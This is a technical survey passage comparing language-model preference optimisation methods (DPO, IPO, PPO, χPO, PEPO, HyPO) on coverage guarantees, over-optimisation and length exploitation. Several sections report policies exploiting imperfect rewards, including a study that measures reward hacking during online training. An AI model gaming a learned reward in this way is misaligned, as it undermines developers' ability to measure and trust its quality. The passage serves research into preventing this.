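Song and colleagues work out how much coverage each method needs, assuming that the responses in the dataset come from the reference policy. *Global coverage* means that there is a constant C such that

π(y) / ref(y) ≤ C for every policy π and every response y.

For every possible response, some policy always gives that response, so the reference policy must give each one a probability of at least 1/C. *Local coverage* requires the limit C only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

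Let ε be the average squared error of the learned reward on responses from the reference policy. Under global coverage with coefficient C, DPO's policy falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times C · √ε. RLHF has a bound of the same form but needs only local coverage. If its reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the KL divergence of the RLHF policy from the reference is at most 2R/β, which keeps the policy close enough to the reference for local coverage to apply.

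The proof that DPO needs global coverage again uses three responses, but now the third has zero probability under the reference policy. Suppose DPO's implicit rewards for the first two are both too low by only 0.01. With β = 0.1, the policy gives each of them e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, of its optimal probability. The remaining 9.5% goes to the third response, which makes the KL divergence from the reference policy infinite. Song and colleagues prove that IPO can fail in the same way, so a finite margin doesn't solve the coverage problem.

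In practice, a language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so the penalty is large rather than infinite. If the third response had a reference probability of 10⁻³⁰, shifting 9.5% of the probability to it would add about 6.3 to the KL divergence. At β = 0.1, the penalty would be 0.63 units of reward, in addition to whatever harm the response itself does. But C would then be at least 10³⁰, making DPO's guarantee too weak to mean anything. The result shows that a close fit to the data can't rule out a bad policy, but not that DPO usually finds one.

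RLHF's guarantee is also loose, since it allows the policy's KL divergence to be as high as 20 when R = 1 and β = 0.1. Song and colleagues note that a response's probability can still rise by an exponentially large factor within such a limit.

### Xu and colleagues' comparison of DPO with PPO

Xu and colleagues compared DPO with reinforcement learning using PPO on dialogue and programming. They also tested iterative DPO, which generates new responses with the current model, labels them and trains on them. The dialogue tests used Llama 2 7B and the programming tests used Code Llama 34B.

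| Test | Fine-tuned start | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF, safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF, helpfulness score | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| HH-RLHF, reward | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| APPS, introductory problems solved | 38.6% | not run | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The safety results fit the coverage argument. A model fine-tuned on general instructions and then trained with DPO gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning the model first on safe responses from the preference dataset, so that the reference policy resembled the data, raised this to 71.8%. Xu and colleagues reached 95.8% when they also removed pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe.

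The programming results are more dramatic but are weaker evidence about coverage. PPO's reward came from running each new program on test cases, so it didn't depend on a learned reward model. On CodeContests, DPO learned from a fixed set of correct and incorrect programs, and after one pass through the data it produced many meaningless snippets. Iterative DPO could use the same test cases, yet it still did worse than the starting model. For many APPS problems, none of the model's five attempts was correct, so Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response. This reintroduced text the model was unlikely to write.

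PPO also needed careful tuning. With a small batch and no extra techniques, it lowered the share of introductory APPS problems solved from 38.6% to 18.0%. This may help explain why the Tülu 3 developers, who tuned PPO only a little, found it slightly worse than DPO.

### How quality rises and then falls

Over-optimisation was first studied carefully in RLHF. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained a second, imperfect one on its labels. They then measured how the first model's scores changed as they optimised against the second. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it wasn't obvious that it would over-optimise too.

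Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to compare the results with the human-written summaries in the dataset. As policies moved further from the reference, win rates first rose and then fell. With a small β, most runs were at their best after about a quarter of one pass through the data. After that, the KL divergence kept growing while quality declined.

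The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference model and showed signs of over-optimisation almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to it. DPO and SLiC behaved alike. IPO stayed closer to the reference model and showed little or no over-optimisation at the largest size.

SLiC's result suggests that infinite margins are only part of the explanation. Its loss for a pair, max(0, 1 − β · M), reaches zero at β · M = 1, so minimising it never requires an infinite margin. But the loss doesn't correct a margin that has grown too large. IPO's loss does, which may be why IPO degraded less.

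Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with a formula that Gao and colleagues had used for RLHF:

quality = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL.

Here a and b are fitted constants, and quality peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). The formula had half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula. The data therefore support a rise and fall in quality, but not this exact curve. Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward had a clear relationship with win rate, so neither was a useful warning.

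The problem also occurs in larger and newer models. More recently, Barla and colleagues trained four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and tested them on AlpacaEval 2. For every model, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. The peak came later than in Rafailov and colleagues' runs, so a rule such as "stop after a quarter of the data" won't transfer from one set-up to another.

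### Length as an easy feature to exploit

Annotators often prefer longer responses, and a policy trained on their preferences can write responses much longer than those in the data. Rafailov and colleagues cite Park and colleagues, who found that DPO models kept writing longer responses during training even after their win rate stopped improving.

Even a slight bias towards length can cause a large drift from the reference model. If the implicit reward rises by 0.01 for each extra token and β = 0.1, an extra 100 tokens multiplies the ratio of a response's probability to its reference probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

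Rafailov and colleagues tested how much of the variation in implicit reward response length alone could explain. Length explained more of it for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and more when β kept the policy close to the reference. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or one that can't move far from the reference, relies on the simplest feature that separates chosen from rejected responses.

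Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, quality still rose and then fell, and the decline may have been worse. The penalised model did better than ordinary DPO on comparisons adjusted for length, but worse when the policy stayed close to the reference. Length is therefore one of several features that training can exploit.

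### Pessimism about unfamiliar responses

Pessimistic methods discount a high estimated reward when the data contain little evidence about the response. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to do this. Suppose a policy gives 1% probability to a response that had a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy. This adds only about 0.09 to the KL divergence, even though the response is now 10,000 times as likely and the data probably contain no evidence about it.

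One remedy adds a chi-squared penalty, which depends on the average of π(y)/ref(y) over the policy's own responses, where π(y) and ref(y) are the probabilities of response y under the new policy and the reference policy. Raising one response's probability from one in a million to 1% adds about 100 to that average. Keeping the chi-squared divergence small also limits the error in the learned reward. If the typical reward error is ε on the reference policy's responses, the average error on the new policy's responses is at most of the order of ε · √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the divergence of the new policy from the reference.

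The resulting method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. With z = π(y)/ref(y), the implicit reward becomes β · (z + log z) instead of β · log z. Huang and colleagues also clip the difference between the two implicit rewards. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the KL-regularised optimum can make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference model. With the extra penalty, the limit is around 11 times.

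One of their examples, with a dataset of 100 pairs, shows the difference. The reference policy gives a decent response (reward 0.5) 50% of the time, an excellent one (reward 1) 0.5% of the time, a bad one (reward 0) 0.5% of the time, and other responses (reward 0) the remaining 49%. About 13% of such datasets contain neither the excellent nor the bad response. The learner then has the information that one of these two has reward 1, but not which one, and in this example it picks the wrong one.

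| Policy | Decent | Bad | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| DPO, best β (about 0.22) | 83% | 8% | 0.42 |
| χPO, β = 0.1 | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

At β = 0.1, DPO does worse than the reference policy. A larger β helps, but it also makes the policy keep more of the worthless responses. Huang and colleagues prove that in a more elaborate example no value of β prevents DPO from failing.

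Their main theorem shows that, with enough data, χPO does nearly as well as any policy whose typical responses the dataset covers well, even if the dataset doesn't cover every possible policy's responses. But the theorem assumes that Bradley-Terry holds, that the model can express χPO's optimum and that the responses in the data come from the reference policy. The best β also depends on quantities that developers don't know.

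Adding a likelihood term to DPO, one of the remedies for falling probabilities, has a similar guarantee only under the further condition that the model can express any mixture of two policies it can express individually. Neural networks generally don't satisfy this condition, and Huang and colleagues show that the method can fail without it. In the example above, the right and wrong guesses lead to policies that give the decent response the same probability, so rewarding the likelihood of responses in the data can't distinguish between them.

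Barla and colleagues address the assumption that the data come from a known policy, which is false for datasets such as UltraFeedback. Their method, PEPO (February 2026), splits the preference data into L parts and trains a separate DPO-style policy on each. When generating text, it gives each response the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns to it, then rescales, so responses on which the policies disagree lose probability. Suppose one policy gives three responses probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%, and another gives them 60%, 35% and 5%. If we leave out a correction term in the full method, the lowest values are 60%, 10% and 5%, which rescale to 80%, 13% and 7%.

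| Method | Guarantee | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| DPO and IPO | Close to the optimum | Global coverage |
| DPO with a likelihood term | Competes with well-covered policies | Known data source, mixtures of policies allowed |
| χPO | Competes with well-covered policies | Data from the reference policy |
| PEPO | Competes with well-covered policies | A finite list of prompts and responses, treated separately |

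PEPO's guarantee covers only this last, simplified setting, and the bound grows with the square of the number of possible responses, so it is meaningless for real text. The case for PEPO is therefore mostly experimental. On AlpacaEval 2, it beat the starting Llama 3 8B model in 76.1% of comparisons, against 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO with a likelihood term. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Each method's score comes from its best point in training, so the scores don't show any later decline. PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off when L was 2 or 3. Larger values hurt two of the models because each policy was trained on too little data.

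PEPO takes more compute to run because every policy has to score the text. The large experiments used a faster token-by-token approximation instead of the exact method in the theorem. PEPO also doesn't produce a single set of model weights, so developers can't easily train its output further. Barla and colleagues say that finding a method that works for general models without knowing where the data came from is an open problem.

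### When new samples help

Sampling from the current policy addresses drift more directly, because the samples show where the policy now puts probability. They don't necessarily need labels. Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) trains on the fixed preference pairs with the DPO loss, and uses fresh, unlabelled responses only to estimate and penalise the KL divergence.

When a 2.8-billion-parameter model was trained to summarise Reddit posts, using HyPO instead of DPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. With Llama 3 8B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7% for HyPO and 28.4% for DPO. HyPO still had a lower win rate than published PPO results on the summarisation task, but it avoids training a reward model. Its gains over DPO suggest that part of DPO's disadvantage comes from the missing penalty rather than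 a lack of labels.

Labelling the new responses can help further. Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety in Xu and colleagues' tests, and online DPO did better than offline DPO in the summarisation experiment by Swamy and colleagues described earlier. Kim and colleagues recommend this approach because each round can move the data towards better responses, which the original dataset may lack. This requires a model that sometimes produces good responses and a labeller that recognises them. In Xu and colleagues' programming tests, the labeller was almost perfect, but the model often produced no correct answer.

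Repeated rounds of DPO can also make a model worse. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) ran three rounds of iterative DPO on Llama 3.2 3B, with 10% of the labels flipped at random. The win rate peaked in the second round and fell in the third. They attribute the fall to errors that accumulate because each round uses the previous policy as its reference. Noise may not be the only cause, since flipping 10% of labels turns an 80% preference into 74%, which still favours the better response. Replacing the reference each round also weakens the constraint that keeps the policy close to the original model, as lowering β would, and could cause over-optimisation even with clean labels.

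One remedy is to use a weighted average of the models from all rounds as the next round's reference model, so the original model keeps some influence.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a more cautious offline stage led to more reward hacking in later online training. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of β, then trained each version online against learned reward models and tracked its accuracy on grade-school mathematics. Their measure of reward hacking, which adds up the amounts by which learned reward outpaced accuracy, rose from 31 at β = 0.31 to 43 at β = 1 and 146 at β = 2.38.

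This is weak evidence that a high β is harmful. The experiment tested only three settings, and it can't isolate the effect of offline training because β also controlled the strength of the penalty in the online stage. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a higher β makes the policy less varied, but their formula implies that the policy should stay closer to the reference, and the three models' measured entropy was almost identical before online training began.
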